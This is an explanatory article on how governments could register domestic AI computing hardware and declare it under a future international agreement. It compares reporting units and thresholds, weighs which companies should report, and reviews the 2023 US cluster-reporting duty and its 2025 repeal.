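# Domestic compute registries and national declarations of AI computing capacity

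## What a national compute declaration is and what it rests on

A national compute declaration is a government's statement to other governments or an international organisation of how much AI computing hardware is on its territory and where it is located. Several groups of researchers have proposed such declarations as the first step in checking compliance with a future agreement on AI. The proposals are modelled on arms control. Under nuclear non-proliferation treaties, states report the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory, and inspectors then check the reports. No known agreement in force requires a state to declare AI hardware.

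AI developers need algorithms, data and computing power, but only computing power comes from physical objects that an inspector can count. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced of these chips.

When the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of missiles, each government was listing its own property. AI chips, however, mostly belong to companies, which buy, rent out, move and resell them, often without having to tell any ministry. A government therefore has to collect this information from firms at home before it can report it to anyone abroad.

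### Chips, clusters and units

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models in data centres; Nvidia's H100 is the usual point of reference. A cluster is a set of these chips networked closely enough to work on one task. A data centre is a building, or part of one, that houses computers, and most do work other than AI. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that there are tens of thousands of data centres worldwide, about 500 of them above 10 megawatts, and that more than 80 per cent of the industry's electricity goes to uses other than AI. A list of a country's data centres is therefore a poor guide to its AI capacity.

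Engineers measure computing speed in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. An H100 performs 989 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so speeds are hard to compare without knowing the number format, or precision. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) multiply the speed in trillions by the bit length, which gives the H100 a score of 989 × 16 = 15,824. The score is about the same at 8 bits because the speed roughly doubles when the bit length halves. Officials can use these scores to add up different chips as H100-equivalents. For example, a thousand chips that each have half an H100's score count as 500.

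Electrical power is the other common measure, because utilities and building owners already record it. The useful figure is IT power, the electrical capacity that serves the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. Dividing IT power by the power draw of one AI chip overstates the number of chips, because servers contain much besides the AI chips. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 5,000 of them draw 3.5 megawatts, but Scher and Thiergart give about 6 megawatts for a data centre that holds 5,000. Dividing 6 megawatts by 700 watts would give about 8,600 chips. Newer chips also do more computing with the same electricity. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year, at which rate new chips could deliver about two and a half times the computing speed on the same power after two years.

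### From the server hall to the treaty body

A hypothetical cluster of 5,000 H100s occupies a rented hall outside a provincial city. Its size and address pass together through four parties before another state sees them.

The operator, the company that runs the data centre, sells space, power and cooling, and may own none of the chips inside. It knows how much electricity the tenant has contracted for, while the tenant knows how many chips it has installed. If the law requires only the operator to report, the government may receive a power figure and a guess at the number of chips. Scher and Thiergart would have both chip owners and data-centre operators register, which would supply the missing chip count, but the same 5,000 chips could then be reported twice.

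A form that asks about each building separately can also hide a large cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts chips in many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them. This matters because, according to Scher and Thiergart, twenty data centres of 5,000 chips each might do the work of one with 100,000 by using methods for training across distant sites. On a building-by-building form, the twenty sites would appear as modest entries with nothing to show that they belong together. If reporting is required only above a certain size, they may not appear at all.

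The operator's and owner's answers go into a compute registry, a government record filled mainly by reports that companies must make. The registry loses accuracy when companies report inconsistently or infrequently. One firm may state chip speed at 8 bits and another at 16, or one may count chips on order while another counts only those that are running. If a firm sells half its chips in March and next reports in December, the registry is out of date until then. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, so companies would have to report planned sales to the state's registry even earlier.

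Officials build the national inventory, the state's own checked total, from the registry and other records. They remove duplicates, compare company reports with sales records, and add what the government itself owns. Coverage is the share of the country's clusters that ends up in the register. A cluster that nobody reported stays missing unless another record points to it, and a careless clerk can delete a real cluster as a duplicate. Scher and Thiergart observe that a duty to disclose every medium or large data centre might include those that run a government's classified networks. The national authority, the domestic office that deals with the treaty, may have no right to see those data centres.

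Finally, the government sends its declaration to the treaty body, the international organisation that receives such statements. Companies gave their data to their own government and may object to its sharing them with foreigners. To protect the companies, officials might merge sites, round numbers or leave out serial numbers. The hall with 5,000 H100s at a known address could become part of "about 40,000 H100-equivalents" in a province. The government removes these details deliberately and can restore them because it still holds them, but no one further along the chain can restore a fact that the operator or owner never supplied.

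### What the proposals would have states declare

The earliest detailed scheme is in an appendix to Baker's (2023) study of nuclear inspections, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Under its hypothetical agreement, states would notify an international organisation of the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifiers of their cutting-edge AI chips and of the machines that make such chips, and would keep this information up to date. Data-centre-grade chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, or briefly in transit between them. Baker presents the scheme as proof that reliable verification is possible with methods already familiar from arms control, and says explicitly that it is not a policy suggestion.

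Inspectors under Baker's scheme would choose identifiers at random from the list and ask the operator to produce the matching chips. The number of checks follows from a short formula. Let *N* be the number of chips on the list, *M* the number whose absence would amount to a serious violation, and *p* the probability with which inspectors want to catch it. In one annual round they must examine

log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*)

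chips. Baker sets *N* at 2.5 billion, deliberately far above current production. A 90 per cent chance of catching 100,000 missing chips then takes about 58,000 checks, and a 90 per cent chance of catching 10,000 takes about 580,000. Baker judges this burden comparable, relative to the size of the world economy, with the one that nuclear inspectors already carry.

The arithmetic works only for chips on the list. For the rest, Baker proposes satellites, monitoring of purchases, and short-notice inspections of suspect sites. Baker argues that together these leave no gap, because a chip at an undeclared site must either have been produced secretly or have left a declared site. This argument holds only once every existing chip is on the list, since a company may have lawfully bought chips years earlier and never had to report them. Baker does not address how a government would compile the first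 list.

Two later reports also assume that a declaration already exists. Baker and colleagues use "declared" to mean self-reported. They focus on what large clusters do and divide checking into three claims: that declared uses of computing power obey the rules, that known AI data centres have no unexplained extra use, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. These claims may come from a company or from a government that answers for the companies on its territory. Baker and colleagues add that a checking system is only as strong as its weakest part. A state with a poor inventory cannot strongly support the claim about hidden sites, however good the technology at the sites it knows about.

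*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates that states could not verify rules on the computations inside data centres today, but could after about five years of serious effort. It makes pessimistic assumptions, the first being that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. Rules and checks would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. This would be difficult for a domestic registry, because a government is least likely to have noticed small sites.

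Scher and Thiergart describe an approach they consider feasible with present technology, in which states report the locations of data centres that house AI chips, identify and count the chips there, and keep a registry up to date, while inspectors check random samples. They rate a registry of chip ownership and location as highly feasible within a year, but warn that the start may be quite difficult because millions of relevant chips already exist and they knew of no central tracking of them. These judgements are consistent if new chips are considered separately from old ones. Officials can track new chips from the few factories that make them. For older chips, they depend on owners' reports, legal compulsion and sellers' records, with which Scher and Thiergart expect to locate only "a significant fraction".

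The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes furthest, because it makes finding the chips a separate duty. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than people at every cognitive task. Article V gives each state 120 days from entry into force to locate and inventory every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and bring it into declared facilities. The state must also file a register by that deadline, listing the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and the network links between them, and update it at least every 90 days.

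In their commentary, Scher and colleagues call mandatory reporting by owners "a foundation" for this work and propose that officials check the reports against several years of sales records. They also write that governments should already be monitoring the location of clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect.

Even so, their timetable does not quite fit their day 120 deadline for the first register. They expect the authorities to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Owners should have reported everything by then, but the authorities would still be tracking down clusters between 16 and 100 in the second year. A perfectly cooperative state would therefore probably file its first register with small clusters missing.

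Scher and colleagues themselves say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, and their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After the two leaders met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That agreement concerns the use of AI, not the counting of chips.

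### Ignorance and deceit

Suppose inspectors find a hall of 2,000 AI chips that a state's declaration omits. The government may have known about the hall and deliberately filed a false declaration. Or the owner may never have reported the hall, and the government honestly declared everything it knew about. The owner may also have lied to the registry, and officials repeated the lie in good faith. The hall would look the same to the inspectors in each case.

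Scher and colleagues distinguish clusters that domestic authorities "accidentally overlooked" from those that a state deliberately concealed, and they consider concealment the graver worry, especially between the United States and China. The nuclear record supports their concern. Baker recounts that older nuclear inspections, which were designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to a weapon despite them. But in those cases, governments were hiding their own programmes. When chips are privately owned, a gap in a declaration is much more likely to be an innocent error. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Chinese officials are unlikely to be able to trace the current holders through the manufacturer's sales records.

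Other governments would have to judge from circumstantial evidence whether omissions from a declaration were honest. A state that can produce its reporting law, its reminders to firms that have not reported, and a history of corrected entries has a case that it acted in good faith. Which clusters are missing is also evidence. A government that is unaware of some clusters should mainly miss small, private and recently resold ones, whereas a government that is cheating has the most to gain from leaving out a large one it controls.

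Neither test settles the case of a government that prefers not to know what computing capacity it has. It could pass a reporting law, understaff the registry and truthfully declare the little that came in. Scher and colleagues see the risk that a country might purposely undermine its own search. Article V leaves little room for this excuse because it requires the government to locate the clusters and file an accurate register, so ignorance is itself a breach. But so strict a rule also puts honest states with ordinary administrative gaps in breach, and a charge that applies to nearly every state has little force against the one that is cheating. Baker's scheme is more lenient and aims only to detect very large numbers of hidden chips.

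Whether an agreement can tolerate gaps in a register depends more on the number of missing chips than on the percentage covered. If a country has a million H100-equivalents and its register covers 99 per cent of them, 10,000 are missing. Scher and colleagues calculate that these, working as one cluster, could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which their treaty bans training, in a little over a day. A lone cluster of 16 H100s would need two years. The agreement is probably safe if the missing chips are spread across hundreds of unconnected server rooms. If they are all in one hall, they could be used for training above the limit.

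## Choosing what to count and who must report it

Officials designing a compute registry have to decide what unit companies report in and which company must report. The schemes that governments and researchers have proposed so far count AI chips, clusters, facilities (whole data centres) or megawatts of power. The choice of unit partly determines what the registry misses, because a company with nothing to report in that unit has no reason to reply.

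### Four units of account

A count of chips comes closest to what an AI agreement would restrict. Officials can compare it with manufacturers' sales, and inspectors can check serial numbers against it. But chips can be moved, and a total does not show whether 10,000 of them are in one hall or a hundred offices. Owners are easier to identify than locations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities for only 15 per cent. The facility search covered only large sites, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

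Scher and Thiergart argue that states checking on one another should track chips rather than data centres, partly because there are few chip factories. They also doubt that outsiders could reliably find the data centres that matter. Each of the scattered 5,000-chip sites that worry them uses only about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, which many existing data centres could supply. Some H100s run on ordinary air cooling, so the building need not look unusual either. They add that inspectors who entered a data centre would only want to know whether it held AI chips and what those chips were doing, so states might as well track the chips from the start.

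They allow an exception for domestic regulation, where a focus on data centres may be enough because companies are less able and less inclined than states to hide things. A national registry serves domestic regulation but also informs other states. Most of the companies reporting to it will obey the law, but foreign governments reading the resulting declaration may suspect the state itself of hiding chips. Officials could reasonably start from a list of facilities to find the chips, but they would still need chip counts to convince anyone abroad.

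Facilities make a good starting point because the large ones are few, fixed and visible. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Each needs land, a building and a large grid connection, so it can't be moved quickly. A 10-megawatt site holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and its cooling equipment is large enough to show in satellite images. The researcher Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres from above found every one over 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents is harder to identify because it may have the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container. A lower size limit would also cover many more facilities, with an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 worldwide above 0.1 megawatts.

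Megawatts are the easiest unit to check, since a meter records them and the electricity company has its own copy of the readings. But as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and nobody has published an estimate of how often such readings would mislead. A register based on power alone would also include cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such sites, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts.

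The cluster is the best unit for measuring the ability to train a large model, but its boundaries are hard to define. The United States has drafted two definitions. The first, in Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered machines in a single data centre joined by links of over 100 gigabits per second. The second, in a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency (Federal Register, 2024), dropped the single-site condition and raised the minimum link speed to 300 gigabits per second. This change would have excluded a cluster with 200-gigabit links, but might have included one spread over several buildings. The proposal still referred to "data center networking", so a company could have disputed whether a cable between two sites counted.

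Google trained its Gemini models across several data centres, and Scher and Thiergart cite public estimates that the training used 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips each. Dropping the single-site condition would bring only some multi-site systems like this into a register. Researchers are developing training methods that need less communication between sites, and a cluster built for those methods could use links slower than any minimum speed set in the rule.

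No single unit of measurement is sufficient, but one form can combine several. The company would report the number and type of chips at each address, the IT power that serves them, and any other sites they are connected to. Regulators could then check these answers against one another. For example, 5,000 H100s draw 3.5 megawatts, not counting other equipment, so a company that reports 5,000 of them at a site with 1 megawatt of IT power has either made a mistake or lied.

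### Converting one threshold into another

Governments usually don't want reports on every chip, so they set a threshold below which nobody has to report. The American threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, and the European one is half a megawatt. Comparing the two requires the speed and power draw of a specific chip.

At the H100's 16-bit speed, about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the American threshold corresponds to

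10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 chips.

At the doubled 8-bit speed, roughly 50,000 H100s reach the threshold. A company with 70,000 would be above it at that speed but below it at the undoubled speed.

The Bureau's 2024 draft named no number format, though it resolved two similar ambiguities, each of which could have changed a company's figure by a factor of two. It specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and that speeds should be stated "without sparsity". Sparsity is a chip feature that skips zeros and lets manufacturers advertise double the speed. The score that Scher and colleagues use, which multiplies speed by bit length, would have removed the ambiguity about number format. The same difficulty affects China's published totals of national computing power.

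The conversion to electricity needs the IT power per chip, including a share of the server around it. Nvidia's specification for its eight-chip H100 server gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Other published figures are slightly lower: Scher and Thiergart's 6 megawatts for 5,000 chips works out at 1.2 kilowatts each, and Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 megawatts for 10,000 at 1 kilowatt. With 1.3 kilowatts, the American threshold comes to

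101,000 × 1.3 kW ≈ 130 MW

in 16-bit format, or about 65 megawatts in 8-bit. The European threshold converts in the other direction:

500 kW ÷ 1.3 kW ≈ 385 chips.

The European limit is thus about 260 times lower, and it applies to the whole building. A site with only 380 H100s would fall just under it, but a site with 200 H100s and 300 kilowatts of ordinary servers would have to report.

The European figure comes from energy law. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi energiatehokkuuslain muuttamisesta* (2024) is a bill to bring an EU directive into Finland's Energy Efficiency Act. It would require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to publish certain information about themselves, and would let the national Energy Authority obtain information and carry out inspections. According to the law firm Krogerus (2026), a Finnish draft from June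 2026 would also extend the screening of foreign investments to new data centres with a potential capacity of about 100 megawatts or more. In the United States, a Senate bill summarised in congress.wiki's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would require data centres of 25 megawatts or more to report their energy and water use every year.

The table puts these thresholds on a common scale, using the H100's 16-bit speed and 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The chip figures for facilities are upper limits because they assume all the stated capacity serves AI chips.

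| Rule or proposal | Threshold as written | H100s | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre, links over 100 Gbit/s | 100,000 | 130 MW |
| US draft rule, 2024 | Over 10²⁰ operations per second, links over 300 Gbit/s | 100,000 | 130 MW |
| US Senate bill, 2026 | Data centre of 25 MW | up to 19,000 | up to 25 MW |
| EU energy-efficiency duty, as in the Finnish bill of 2024 | Data centre with 500 kW of installed IT power | up to 385 | 0.5 MW |
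| Finnish investment-screening draft, 2026 | New data centre with about 100 MW of potential capacity | up to 77,000 | up to 100 MW |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence, 2025 | Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 0.02 MW |

The government thresholds are all too high for the draft agreement. Even the lowest, Europe's, exempts sites with more than twenty times the number of chips the agreement permits. Other proposals fall in between. Koopmanschap and Barten list two of them. One, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence from 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 100 H100s. The other, by Aguirre, would start at 10¹⁸, or about 1,000 H100s.

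A high threshold keeps the registry small. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its limits for models and clusters in 2024. But a limit on speed does not limit what a company can train, because a slower cluster can run for longer. The executive order also required reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster at the hardware threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would perform that many in about 12 days. A cluster half as fast, which nobody would have had to report, would take about 23 days.

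### Choosing the company that reports

A single data hall can involve a landlord who owns the building, an operator who runs it, a company that owns the chips and a cloud customer who uses them remotely. The landlord is the easiest to find, through the land register, but usually knows the least. The operator knows who its tenants are and cannot easily leave the country. The chip owner has the invoices and serial numbers but may be a leasing company abroad. The customer knows what the chips are doing but may not know which building they are in.

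In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue for relying on compute providers, the companies that supply computing power to AI developers, much as governments already rely on banks to check customers' identities and record payments. Providers are well placed to do this because they track how much hardware each customer uses and for how long, at least for billing. Heim and colleagues would regulate the legal entity rather than the individual data centre, so that one report would cover all of a company's sites. The rules would also cover firms that supply computing power only to themselves, since an AI company could otherwise escape them by describing its use as internal.

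Ansari points out that providers' records leave out chips that companies keep on their own premises, and that no provider can see what a customer rents from its competitors. Officials who used these records for an inventory could also count chips twice. The executive order, for example, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models. Those reports would describe the use of chips that a hardware register would already count under the cloud company that owns them.

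Small differences in legal wording can change which company must report. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) quotes a California bill that places a reporting duty on the "owner or operator" of a data centre and a Colorado bill that places one on "operators". If the owner and operator are different companies, each could assume under the California wording that the other has reported, unless the law makes both liable.

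The federal executive order applied to anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a large cluster, but the Bureau's draft covered only the events of "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one. A company that had owned its cluster for years might have argued that it had nothing to report, although the draft's introduction suggests that the Bureau meant to include existing clusters. The draft also covered companies according to where they were incorporated. It included the foreign branches of American companies but not a foreign company that owned chips in Virginia without using an American entity. That was reasonable for surveying the country's industry, which was the Bureau's legal purpose, but a state that has to declare the chips on its territory needs a reporting duty based on where the chips are.

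Suppose Alder runs a data centre, Birch owns the 5,000 H100s inside it, and Cedar rents all of them to train a model. All three roles are ordinary in the industry. The next table shows what officials would receive under three versions of the law.

| Who must report | Alder (operator) | Birch (chip owner) | Cedar (customer) | Total in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who runs, owns or uses AI chips | 6.5 MW, which officials convert to 5,000 chips | 5,000 chips | 5,000 chips | 15,000 |
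| Anyone who possesses a cluster | Nothing: it owns no chips | Nothing: it has handed over control | Nothing: it only buys a service | 0 |
| Owners report chips, operators name the owners on their site | Names Birch and gives 6.5 MW | 5,000 chips at Alder's address | Nothing | 5,000 |

Under the first law, Alder, Birch and Cedar all truthfully report the same cluster, so the total is three times too high. An official might notice the duplication if all three gave the same address, but Cedar may not know the address, and Alder's figure is in megawatts, which makes it harder to match with the others. Under the second law, each company could argue that it doesn't have to report. A court might decide which of them possessed the cluster, but the government would have filed its declaration by then.

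The third law gives the right total because officials add up only the owners' figures and use the operator's report to check them. If Birch fails to report, officials can still find it through Alder's report. If Birch is a foreign company that ignores officials' letters, the law can make Alder responsible for the count. Alder can then use its rental contract to require Birch to supply the count.

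This arrangement can still fail if the threshold applies to each owner. Suppose companies have to report only when they own more than 3,000 chips, and Birch sells 2,500 of its 5,000 H100s to Cedar. The chips stay in place and connected, but neither company now reaches the threshold, so the cluster disappears from the registry even though neither has made a false declaration. The law should apply the threshold to all the chips at a site or on one network, whoever owns them. Alder, which supplies 6.5 megawatts to the hall, is best placed to notice that the total exceeds the threshold.

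### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold that suits one year may not suit the next, because chips become faster and training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, training that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

Better hardware has opposite effects on thresholds set in computing speed and those set in power. If computing speed per watt keeps growing by a factor of about 1.6 each year, a cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations per second will need about 20 megawatts after four years, rather than 130. More companies will be able to afford one, so more will have to report even if the law stays the same. A site with half a megawatt will have room for about 2,500 H100-equivalents instead of 385, so the power threshold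 will exempt more computing capacity.

Whether governments should raise or lower the reporting thresholds depends on what worries them. The Bureau said its updates might limit the number of additional companies that had to report, which implies higher thresholds. That is defensible if the aim is to follow the most advanced developers, since whoever has the most chips will probably continue to have the most capable models. Governments would need to lower the threshold in an agreement meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of such an agreement to fail as the threshold drops, because small sites leave so few traces.

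It makes sense to set the reporting threshold well below the size that seems dangerous today. A company can easily record a purchase of 500 chips at the time, but if the government asks only five years later, the company may have sold the chips or closed down. Scher and Thiergart thought the executive order's threshold was probably too high for tracking chips. A lower threshold would burden small firms and universities, though letting them file a short yearly report would reduce that burden.

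### Military sites and data centres that do not exist yet

Some clusters belong to armed forces or intelligence agencies, or to contractors who are not allowed to discuss them. The law may exempt these clusters from a registry for companies. A contractor that reported one anyway might reveal the address of a secret site to every official with access to the database. Scher and Thiergart advise governments against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because they would be much harder to inspect there.

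For military sites, counting chips has an advantage over listing facilities, because a government could record only how many chips it had delivered to the defence ministry and include them in the national total without giving an address. Foreign governments could compare that total with manufacturers' sales, but they would not know whether the military chips formed one large cluster or many small ones unless the state chose to show them. Electricity records would be of little help, because a military site may not need the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to produce tens of megawatts or more.

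Plans raise the opposite problem, since companies announce far more data centres than they build. In Finland, developers have asked the national grid company about connections for more than 50,000 megawatts of data centres, though the country's electricity demand peaks at about 15,000. Even if a third of the requested power went to cooling and other overhead, the rest could run about 26 million H100s, more than all the AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Borenius' *Government Prepares New Grid Connection Priority Rules* (2026) puts signed grid connection agreements at only 5,000 megawatts. An enquiry costs a developer little, and a developer can ask about several sites when it intends to build on one.

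Officials still have reasons to ask companies about their plans. The Bureau's draft would have required them to notify it every quarter of any qualifying activity planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have covered plans up to 15 October. Six months gives officials time to prepare an inspection, and a company has probably already ordered the chips for activity planned that soon. The US Senate bill calls for five-year projections, which are mostly useful for estimating how many staff the registry will need.

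Planned capacity should have its own column on the form, with the expected opening date and whether the company has a signed grid contract. The national total should include only chips that have arrived, whether or not they are switched on. If companies could leave out chips still in their boxes, a state could keep thousands in a warehouse and truthfully declare none of them.

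## The US reporting duty of 2023 and its repeal

On 30 October 2023, President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to make the owners of very large AI clusters report them. The department surveyed some companies and drafted a rule requiring regular reports. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, when the rule was still a draft.

### The order and the law behind it

The duty, in section 4.2(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14110, applied to companies, individuals and other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. According to the text in the Federal Register, their reports had to include each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A government could build a basic national declaration from those reports, but it would struggle to check them because owners did not have to state the number or type of their chips. Officials cannot easily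 compare a total in operations per second with a manufacturer's sales records.

Biden had the Commerce Secretary define which computing clusters had to be reported, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary did so, an interim threshold of about 100,000 H100s in one data centre applied, so officials could start work without waiting for the definition.

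As worded, however, the order did not itself require companies to report. Biden gave the Secretary 90 days to require reports, so an owner would have to report only after the Secretary had sent it a demand or issued a rule.

The law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) explains that the legal power to make such demands came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. The Act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. It expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. A 2012 executive order had already delegated these powers to the Commerce Department, which passed them to the Bureau of Industry and Security, so Biden needed no new legislation.

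In return, the Bureau had to tie its questions to the national defence. It argued in the Federal Register that makers of aircraft, tanks and surveillance equipment were building AI models into their products. The government therefore needed to know, it said, how many American companies were developing the most capable models, or had the hardware to do so, to decide whether to stimulate more development. This is a good reason to count clusters of 100,000 chips, but a weaker one to count a hospital group's 500 chips, which have little bearing on military supply even though they would belong in a declaration under a treaty with a low threshold.

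### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose AI models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

That choice of recipients left a gap. In the earlier example, a mailing list of model developers would include Cedar, the customer, but not Alder or Birch, and Cedar might not know where the cluster was.

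The White House also presented the reporting duty mainly as a check on models. Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024) quotes the administration's announcement that it had invoked the Defense Production Act to make developers report vital information, "especially AI safety test results". Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, told the press that regulators wanted to know AI systems were safe before they were released.

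The Bureau later wrote that the survey had collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)", the part of the order that covers both models and clusters, so some companies evidently replied. But the Bureau did not say how many companies it had asked, how many had answered or how many clusters they had reported. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the response rate, let alone the share of the country's large clusters that the survey covered.

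### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 11 September 2024, the Bureau proposed a rule to keep the survey information current by requiring regular notifications about very large training runs and clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second. The draft in the Federal Register would have set four notification dates a year, in the middle of January, April, July and October, each with the six-month look-ahead described earlier.

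The notification was only an email saying that such an activity was under way or planned. The Bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. If the Bureau told the company that its answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any further clarifying questions, though it could ask for more time.

Suppose a company decided in February to install 120,000 H100s in September. It would notify the Bureau on 15 April. If the Bureau sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would be due by 31 May. Even with one round of corrections, officials would probably have them by late June, more than two months before the cluster opened.

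The schedule would work less well for a quick purchase. A company that decided on 20 April to buy an existing cluster in June would not have to notify anyone until 15 July, and the Bureau might not learn the details until the end of August. That is fast enough for a study of American industry, but it would be far too slow for the draft treaty on superintelligence, which calls for 14 days' advance notice of chip transfers.

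The rule also listed topics that the Bureau's questions had to address, but the list did not specifically mention a cluster's location or computing power, which Biden had told the department to collect. It covered training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the results of safety tests, and other information about the models' safety or about national security risks. The Bureau could still have asked about location and computing power, since the list was a minimum and the rule's introduction repeated the order's requirements. But a later official could have complied with the list without asking where a cluster was.

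The draft also dealt poorly with sales and closures. A company had to notify the Bureau when it acquired a cluster, but the binding text did not require it to report disposing of one. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this by email for seven quarters after its last notification, and could then stop. If it sold its cluster in the first of those quarters, it could still truthfully send all seven confirmations. The rule's introduction mentioned "additions, updates, or changes" to earlier information, which suggests that the Bureau wanted to hear about sales, but the regulation itself should have required companies to report them.

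The reporting work looked modest for companies. The Bureau estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on it, including the questions about models. It expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. Split among 15, the total is about 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one employee's time every quarter. The Bureau described these companies as well-resourced technology businesses, so the workload alone was unlikely to stop them from answering. A registry that also covered universities and small firms would need a much shorter form.

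In *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, the law firm Hinckley Allen warned clients of possible civil and criminal penalties for refusing to report, and expected a final rule within months. In the United States, nobody can be penalised for ignoring a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid approval number from the White House budget office. The Bureau planned to use the number it already had for its industrial surveys, which avoided one source of delay.

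The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. The Bureau particularly sought comments on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store information that it called extremely sensitive. Protecting that information is difficult because a single office holding the address of every large American cluster would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The draft provided for confidentiality but did not describe a secure system for receiving the answers, and it asked companies to send their notifications to an ordinary email address. Agencies normally respond to comments when they publish a final rule, so commenters had no formal answer from the Bureau while the rule remained a draft.

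### How the duty ended

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which lists it as item (ggg) among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. The opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, but gives no reason specific to AI. The order also directs the President's domestic and economic policy advisers to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders.

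Some papers, including Ansari's, mistakenly name Executive Order 14179 as the repeal. The confusion is understandable, because the order begins by saying that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". But its text, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". The order instead required officials to identify any agency work done under Biden's order that might conflict with a policy of maintaining American dominance in AI, and then to suspend, revise or rescind it.

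The Bureau's draft might have passed that test. The Bureau had officially justified it as a way to support the competitiveness of American industry and the supply of AI to the armed forces, aims that the new administration shared. Trump had withdrawn the instruction to collect the reports but left the Defense Production Act and the 2012 delegation in place, so the Bureau could have sent out another survey immediately if its leaders had wanted one.

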